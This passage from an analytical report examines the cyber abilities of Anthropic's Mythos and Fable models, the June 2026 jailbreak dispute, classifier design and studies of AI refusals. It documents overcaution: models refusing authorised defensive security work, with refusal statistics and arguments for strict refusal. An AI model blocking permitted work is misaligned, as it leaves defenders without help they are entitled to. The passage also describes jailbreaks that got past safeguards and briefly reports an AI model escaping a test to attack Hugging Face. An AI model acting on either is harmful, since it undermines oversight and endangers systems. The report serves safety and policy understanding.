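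Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the measurements behind this decision in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. When the researchers asked it to turn these flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed the flaws, so the exploits endangered only people who had not updated the browser.

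The researchers also ran their models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from one to five. At level five, an attacker takes complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully up-to-date programs.

Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. Engineers at an AI company have more technical skill than typical novices, but they would not normally be able to write such exploits either. The model's ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for this work, which is a good reason to expect other companies' models to acquire it too.

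Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unrepaired, so the company withheld the details. For some flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of a document it was withholding. Once the flaw is repaired and the document is public, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the document since publishing the hash.

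### What Epoch AI found

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the model sounding formidable. In June 2026, Epoch AI, an outside research group, published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which compared the company's claims with the public evidence. The review treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and reached a different conclusion about each.

The reviewers combined about fifteen exploit tests into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI attributes this view to early comparisons, several of which used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview. In some of the others, both models scored close to the maximum.

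The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it (3.6 times the baseline) in May. But these organisations were also searching much harder than before, partly with Anthropic's credits. If the number of flaws found grows in line with spending, a company could get the May rise from an older model by spending 3.6 times as much on it.

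The best test of the model itself may be curl, a widely used program for transferring data, because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four more that turned out not to be real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. The model's main advantage in this kind of work may be fewer false alarms, because a model that can write an exploit can also check whether a suspected flaw is real. The curl result doesn't fit this well, since four of the five reports were wrong, but the maintainers still considered the number of false alarms low.

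Epoch AI concluded that the abilities of the Mythos models were more than hype. Its review supports Anthropic's most important reason for the limited release, the model's skill at developing exploits, which is where the improvement is clearest. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name this skill as one of the company's primary motivations. The thousands of flaws that Anthropic advertised are weaker support, because an older model with the same budget might have found many of them.

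The seven-month estimate also suggests roughly how long the head start could last. On the earlier trend, leading models would have reached the same level around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 across the full confidence interval. Defenders would need to repair a lot of software in that time.

Other outside evidence is broadly consistent with this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) is more sceptical, but it quotes a person who said the model could find more flaws than its predecessors with less careful instructions. That would make it more useful to less skilled attackers, which was one of Anthropic's concerns.

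Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations. A week later, Anthropic released a restricted version of the technology to the public.

### Fable 5 and its classifiers

On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

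The classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's early data. The rate for security professionals could be much higher, because the average includes most users, who never ask about security. If 3% of all sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the average could still be under 5%.

Anthropic tested whether people could get past the safeguards with a jailbreak, a technique that makes a model give answers its provider meant to block. It was most worried about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a range of harmful abilities at once. Outside testers who competed for rewards found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. An unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its individual harmful requests about cyber attacks, even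 when the requests used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

Anthropic warned at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could notice an attacker in time. It began keeping all data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including data from business customers, for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

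### The four categories

In early July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block. Mitchell (2026) reported on the list on July 3 in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The list sorts security work into four categories by how useful it is to attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | What belongs to it | Intended treatment |
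|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing or spreading malware, destroying data, knocking services offline, sabotaging power or water supplies, hiding from security software, removing stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, breaking into systems and moving through networks, testing industrial, telecoms or financial systems, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
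| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, researching a target in open sources, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure programming, repairing known flaws, debugging, installing updates, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart, training staff | Allow, and treat a block as a probable error |

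Some professions do work that falls into both the benign and prohibited categories. An analyst may take malware apart to learn how it works, but a tester may not build an imitation of it. Anthropic blocks the prohibited techniques even though defenders use some of them, because they can do so much harm and are common in real attacks.

The classifier treats a penetration tester with a signed contract the same as a criminal because it can't check the contract. Anthropic addresses this with its Cyber Verification Program.

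Finding flaws falls into two categories that are hard to tell apart. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models would also find, since defenders benefit from repairing them, but it wants to block the discovery of flaws that only Fable 5 or a top expert could find. How hard a flaw is to find is difficult to judge before someone has found it, so the classifier presumably has to estimate this from the request and the code. The boundary also moves as other models improve. Looking for a flaw that only Fable 5 could find in June would count as low-risk by December if several other models could find it by then, as may happen.

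These classifiers don't cover fraud unless it involves malware or some other cyber attack. A phishing email that delivers malware is prohibited, but an email that persuades a retired person to send money falls outside all four categories. Separate classifiers block some of the excluded topics, though Anthropic doesn't specify which topics. Other safeguards would therefore have had to catch most of the emails in the Reuters test of phishing aimed at older people.

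### The safety margin and its price

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave the model a wide safety margin so that it could make Fable 5's other abilities widely available, and accepted that many harmless requests would be blocked as a result.

An invented example shows how many harmless requests a larger margin can block. Suppose users send 10,000 requests about security, of which 100 are dangerous. With a small margin, the classifier stops 90 of the dangerous requests and 200 harmless ones. With a large margin, it stops 99 dangerous requests and 1,500 harmless ones. The larger margin stops nine more dangerous requests but also blocks 1,300 more harmless ones, or about 144 for each additional dangerous one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage those nine requests could do, and it may well be for a model that can write exploits for up-to-date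 software.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A user who gets just past the classifier usually gets help only with harmless requests that Anthropic blocked as a precaution. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the user one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal one gets them a whole class of it.

This explains why Anthropic can admit that somebody has bypassed its safeguards and still maintain that nothing dangerous has happened. It also makes such admissions harder for outsiders to assess, because they have to know where the margin ends before they can tell whether getting past the classifier matters. The first public dispute about Fable 5 was largely about this.

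### Three days in June

Amazon warned the US government about Fable 5 two days after the model became available. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied mainly on unnamed sources, Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and shared a report by its researchers on how they had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's decision to go to the government was surprising because the company is a major investor in Anthropic and a partner in Project Glasswing. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

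The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, and that the caller cited a national security threat but gave no further details.

Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was issued under export control law, which governs the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic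 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, although the order did not directly prohibit Americans from using them. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

Anthropic complied but publicly objected the same day. It said the letter gave no specific reason and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it described the report's results as "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all releases of new leading models.

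The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, likewise says the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic replies that nothing needed urgent fixing. The main dispute is therefore over how serious the failure was, which had not been settled when the government issued the order.

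### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining the report with the government, Amazon and others, and gave its findings on June 30. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this code in its June 12 statement, although it was the part most likely to worry the government.

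The company then gave the same work to weaker models. Many, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic lists for the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart.

This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers didn't get anything from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what other users might have produced with the same bypass. Strong and weak models both find easy flaws, so a test on easy flaws can't distinguish between them. To rule out a more serious problem, testers would have to use the bypass on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can exploit and check that it fails. Anthropic's statement that the technique exposed no such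 abilities may be based on such tests, but it doesn't describe any.

Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the company says the answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block other techniques. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the change was worth making.

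When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had just found could do the same work. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, the user may still get the same flaws from it, which makes the repair slightly absurd. The classifier makes more sense as a precaution against later uses of the bypass, or as a way to reassure the government.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, after almost three weeks. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were also that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed to stop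 the release. But the public learned of the testers' view through Anthropic, which had an interest in quoting the most favourable part.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks promptly. It still wants a law to govern such cases. On June 12 it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts.

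### Whether outsiders thought it was minor

Most of the security professionals who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. The best informed was Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If so, Fable 5 found no unknown flaws in software that people use. She thought the report showed ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic couldn't block such work without making the model worse at defence.

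Anthropic gave Moussouris her copy and asked for her opinion. She appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, so the dozens of other security experts who signed an open letter with her were apparently defending Fable 5 without having seen the evidence against it. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the reported problems.

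The experts know these tools well, and their view on finding flaws is close to Epoch AI's. Their view on exploits is harder to reconcile with the evidence, since Epoch AI found Mythos Preview far ahead of GPT-5.5. Their letter is therefore better evidence that an export ban was the wrong response than that the failure was minor.

Senator Mark Warner instead criticised how the order was made, an objection that would stand even if Amazon had found something serious. He told CyberScoop that some restrictions on exporting AI models might be justified, but only through a transparent process with clear rules.

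CNAS was less dismissive of the report, saying the researchers had apparently been able to extract information useful for cyber attacks. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, because information about a flaw can be useful to an attacker even if it is easy to get from another model.

Anthropic places the reported behaviour inside the safety margin, which mostly contains low-risk work. But its own categories list exploit development as high-risk, and the exception for things that other models can already do applies only to finding flaws. On a strict reading, Fable 5 should have blocked the exploit demonstration as high-risk. The demonstration may still have been harmless. In the CyberDualEval tests, some demonstrations of a flaw were close to a usable attack while others gave the models almost no help, and the public descriptions of Amazon's report don't make clear which kind this was.

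The failure was probably real but small. Moussouris and Anthropic both read the report and agree on this, Anthropic's comparison with other models is specific enough for others to repeat, and nobody has publicly described a more dangerous result from the same technique. But neither Amazon nor the government has publicly accepted that the failure was minor. The government lifted its controls only after Anthropic added the new classifier, so the return of Fable 5 doesn't show that officials had changed their minds.

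A later comparison gives some independent support to the broader claim that Fable 5's safeguards are strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI on July 29, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to give such help for less than $300. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so we can't infer from this result how the June version would have performed.

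### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute lasted so long partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Software flaws have had the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for years. In its July publication, Anthropic proposed an equivalent for AI, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

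Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the points.

| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they have? | Existing tools or weaker models do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it work for? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or techniques |
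| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort does an attack then take? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is available soon, but they can't lower it. A company can still influence the score itself.

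Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would get CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would probably also get CJS-0. That rating would suit Anthropic, which drafted the scale just after the dispute. But the principle is sensible, because someone who can already get an exploit from Haiku 4.5 gains nothing by tricking Fable 5 into writing it. Researchers use the same idea, called uplift, to measure the harm from AI in general.

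The drawback is that a jailbreak's score depends partly on how careless other companies are. If one provider leaves a powerful model poorly protected, the same failure in a competitor's model gets a lower score, because attackers can already get the help elsewhere. For the same reason, a jailbreak that removed every safeguard from a weak model could still get CJS-0. The scale is therefore useful for judging how much danger a new jailbreak adds, but it can't replace tests like FAR.AI's, which show how well a company's safeguards work.

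Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It has also begun accepting reports of possible cyber jailbreaks from outside researchers through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, and is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

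By November the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria that closely resemble Anthropic's first three questions.

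### The safeguards of Fable 5.2

Anthropic has since upgraded the model twice. *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* (Kelly, 2026) covered the first upgrade on September 2, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the second on November 9. As before, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model. The public gets the version with strong safeguards, and organisations can apply for the other.

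Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the classifiers still block high-risk security work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, along with most biology research. Blocked security requests go to Opus 4.8, as before, and blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

The main change in Fable 5.2 is that its classifiers interrupt people less often. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Security blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

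Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is true, nearly all of the blocks that were eliminated must have been mistakes or part of the safety margin, and the company now identifies harmless requests more accurately. But more lenient classifiers would also block fewer requests. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests each version lets through. The comparison is also with Fable 5.1 rather than the original Fable 5, so it doesn't show whether users have regained everything they lost when Anthropic tightened the classifiers in June.

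New evidence on Epoch AI's question about finding flaws is still mixed. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while the less powerful Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. That lead is modest, and either model might have recalled some of the flaws from its training data, since they were already public. The improvement looks larger in real use. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 produced roughly twice the results of Mythos 5.1 when searching for flaws in Firefox.

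Pogorelec also reports that companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can now have Mythos 5.2 search their code without going through the Cyber Verification Program. They do this through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they get fixed. This gives defenders the stronger model's help with one task, but not access to its other abilities. A penetration tester without verified access gets much less from the upgrade, because requests that Fable 5.2 blocks still go to Opus 4.8, a model older than the first Fable.

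## Security professionals refused by mistake

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests to Fable 5 as a safety margin. Older chatbots also refused requests from defenders, but unintentionally. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers authorise this work, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

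They analysed 2,390 conversations, each with one request and one reply. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, all from 2024. The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. These refusals include replies that gave only generic advice, which Yang and colleagues would probably have counted as bounded assistance in 3R-Bench.

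The models refused none of the requests for help with reading logs, but they refused 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about system hardening. Hardening means changing a system's settings to make it more difficult to attack, so it is odd that the models refused these requests most often.

Requests were refused more often when they contained a word associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". They were also refused more often when the user claimed to be authorised, for instance by saying they belonged to a defending team.

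| Requests compared | Refused with the feature | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-related word, all requests | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Statement of authorisation, all requests | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Statement of authorisation, only requests with an attack-related word | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The 50% refusal rate in the last row is the highest in the study, but the published percentages imply that it comes from only about ten requests, which is too few to draw conclusions from.

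Another weakness of the first two rows is that they seem to compare different requests from different students, although Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without attack-related words as equivalent in meaning. A student who mentions a payload may also be asking for something riskier. To test the effect of authorisation more directly, the researchers removed the statements of authorisation from refused requests and asked again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, because models sometimes grant a request they refused a few minutes earlier, as Grok did for Reuters, and the researchers don't report repeating the requests unchanged.

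It is fairly clear that stating authorisation didn't help, but less clear whether it did harm. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such statements as suspicious because attackers often make them up, which would be reasonable.

The researchers counted refusals with a program that searched the replies for typical phrases, including "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain. Three of them checked 200 replies by hand and classed 35% as refusals, compared with the program's 50%. The researchers conclude that their rates are upper bounds. But the program also missed some refusals, and across all 2,390 conversations the two kinds of error might roughly cancel out. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% may therefore be about right, but the high rate for malware analysis is more doubtful.

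The study doesn't show how the refusals affected the teams' performance. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result.

### Complaints about newer models

Security professionals complained about Fable 5 within a day of its release. InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026) relays interviews and posts gathered by TechCrunch. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, wrote that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of the startup Tolmo found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a switch to the older model.

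The most serious case so far involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then used an open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

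Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, writes that the attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test in which its safeguards were deliberately off. Bianco also writes that the change of model delayed Hugging Face's response, but neither source gives the length of the delay. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an incident. His company benefits when people choose open models. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face is more restrained and says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

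Mistaken blocks also affect people with no interest in security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to attacks.

In November, a developer asked Claude Code to look for simple flaws in the developer's own project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, reports that Claude Code found a flaw that took one line to fix, and that the safeguards then stopped the work, even though Anthropic's usage policy permits it. The developer didn't say which Claude model was involved, and Cornelißen rightly treats the story as one person's experience. People rarely write about requests that go through,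 so complaints like these can't show how common the problem is.

### Why both errors can't disappear together

Suppose ten people send a chatbot exactly the same request, and one of them is an attacker. A classifier that uses only the text must either block all ten, wrongly refusing nine people, or let all ten through, which helps the attacker. More training can't change this, because the ten requests are identical.

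Most requests from attackers and defenders differ, so a better classifier can reduce both mistaken refusals and mistaken compliance. Some mistaken refusals are also avoidable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring work such as virology. But when attackers and defenders ask for the same thing in the same way, reducing one error increases the other unless the provider learns something from outside the conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes identity checks for this reason.

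The problem is worse because attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, users send 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones.

| | Malicious requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | 99,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | 1,998 |
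| Let through | 5 | 97,902 |

The classifier blocks 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones. Although it classifies 98% of requests correctly, about 21 of every 22 it blocks are legitimate.

The result depends heavily on how many requests are malicious. If 1,000 of the same total were malicious, the same classifier would block about two legitimate requests for each malicious one. If ten were, it would block about 210 for each. Even when a provider's classifier is excellent, most of the people it blocks can be innocent, so users can't infer from their own experience that the classifier is bad.

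### Judging the answer instead of the user

Providers could judge a request by what the answer would do instead of relying on what users claim. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposed five properties for making this judgment in February 2026. The paper describes a test in which three leading models received two versions of a request that involved collecting passwords from cloud storage and erasing the records of the visit. All three refused the version that opened by stating a malicious purpose and complied with the other, though the actions were identical.

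Security experts then rated the request itself. They judged that the answer would carry out core steps of a theft, could do moderate harm, and had little defensive value, according to *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary by Irregular, the company behind the research. A provider that followed these ratings would have grounds to refuse both versions.

The framework can also favour the user, as when a developer asks a coding agent to check a web application's private code for common types of flaw.

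| Dimension | What it measures | Rating for this request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out, from almost none to nearly all | Minimal: it may reveal weak points but doesn't exploit them |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user is an attacker, from negligible to catastrophic | Low: the harm would probably stay within one application |
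| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer shows, from none to more than ten years' experience | Apprentice: about one to three years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security, from negligible to essential | Significant: it helps against several kinds of attack |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this, from almost never to routinely | Quite common |

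The researchers gave the first rating to this kind of request and the last to a very similar one. The middle three ratings are estimates, and the risk would be higher if the application handled hospital records, for example. The strictest of the researchers' three sample policies allows only requests with low risk and a real defensive benefit, and this request should be allowed even under that policy.

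If the developer also wants an exploit for every flaw, the contribution rating rises to "meaningful", because the answer would do the main technical work of an attack. Exploits still help defenders. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, explains in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. If the developer then asks the agent to find other people's vulnerable systems and attack them, the answer would carry out nearly the whole attack, and refusal is easy to justify.

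These distinctions are finer than a ban on topics. For example, the researchers compared two requests to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a type of network device. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue Anthropic used to classify its banned accounts, lists both under the same technique. The researchers' framework rates the Windows request as less risky, easier and much more common among honest users, which seems right.

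The framework is still a proposal, and its researchers don't report how many attackers or defenders a chatbot would turn away if it followed one of their policies. People assigned the ratings by hand, and experts sometimes disagreed about them. The researchers admit that ratings on the last dimension are highly subjective and should come from data on real use. The framework also considers one request at a time, so it would miss an attack that someone splits into harmless-looking parts. The researchers call it "necessary but not sufficient" for that reason.

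Ignoring stated intent entirely also seems too strong. Although attackers have a reason to claim innocence, hardly anyone has a reason to falsely admit bad intent. If a user says the application belongs to a company they want to rob, a chatbot should refuse to check its code, however well the request scores on the five dimensions. Providers could use the framework when the user gives an innocent reason or none, as is usual, and refuse when the user admits bad intent.

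Campbell and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. They want models to use more of the conversation to analyse intent better, and to take authorisation into account. More context would probably have helped the students, whose requests each stood alone, but it would also help an attacker patient enough to make up a longer story.

### The case for strict refusal

The attackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign and the criminal who extorted 17 organisations both deceived Claude about the purpose of their work. A false purpose is easy to invent, so if a chatbot accepted every plausible one, its safeguards would stop only attackers who were honest or careless.

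A missed attack can also do far more harm than a wrongful refusal. A small share of attacks causes most of the damage, according to the framework's researchers, while most wrongful refusals waste a little time. If each of the 1,998 wrongful blocks in the example costs a professional $50 worth of work, the total is $99,900. If one of the 100 malicious requests would have led to a $1 million theft and the other 99 to nothing, the classifier has a 95% chance of blocking the request behind the theft. On average it prevents $950,000 of damage, more than nine times the cost of the wrongful blocks.

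The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) gives another reason for caution in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. He argues that many professionals know how to do terrible things, but the long training that gives them this skill also teaches them ethics. AI can give the ability to people who never had that training. This argument is strongest for requests that require real expertise, and it doesn't justify blocking a blog post.

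Starting strict also has an advantage, because a provider can't take back an exploit once its chatbot has handed it over. Suiche, who had complained about Fable's blocks, still told TechCrunch that it is better to launch with tight limits and relax them over time than to let dangerous requests through by accident.

These arguments are good, but they depend on what a refusal prevents. In the example, the benefit is $950,000 only if blocked attackers give up. If nine in ten of them would get equally good help elsewhere, the benefit falls to $95,000, and the classifier does slightly more harm than good. Wrongful refusals can also differ in how much harm they do. Most of the 1,998 may be trivial, but one could block a hospital's security team in the middle of an attack.

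### What evidence would fix the balance

The result depends heavily on the share of security requests that are malicious. Only the providers can estimate that share, and they haven't published an estimate.

Providers would also need to publish both kinds of error for the same classifier and the same types of request. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biology questions, uses a measure called Youden's J. For a classifier, this is the share of dangerous requests it blocks minus the share of harmless requests it blocks. The classifier in the example scores 95% minus 2%, or 93 points. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero, so the measure is much more informative than a refusal rate. But it can't be used to decide how to balance the two kinds of error. A classifier that blocked all 100 malicious requests and 7% of the rest would also score 93, but it would block 4,995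 more legitimate requests to stop five more malicious ones.

Wrongful blocks are much easier to measure than missed misuse. Experts who read 100 randomly chosen blocked requests from the example would find about 95 harmless ones. Only about one in 20,000 of the requests that got through is malicious, so reviewers could read a thousand of them without finding any. Providers would have to look for missed misuse through investigations and reports from victims. But they could publish their rates of wrongful blocks now, broken down by task, and the difficulty of measuring missed misuse doesn't justify waiting.

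What people do after a refusal is the hardest thing to establish. Repeating the student competition could partly answer this for defenders, if the organisers randomly gave some teams a stricter model and compared how long teams took to stop an intrusion. Organisations can also keep records, and Bianco advises them to monitor how often their models refuse. For attackers, researchers would need to know how many gave up, how many lost time and how many switched to another service. The database that Aguirre and colleagues proposed, linking misuse of AI to actual attacks, could help if it included refused requests as well as successful ones.

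## Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

When a defender and an attacker send the same request, a provider can tell them apart only with information from outside the conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic now collect some of that information from people who apply for verified access, which has looser safeguards than other users get. Applicants prove their identity and describe their security work.

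### What an unverified user meets at OpenAI

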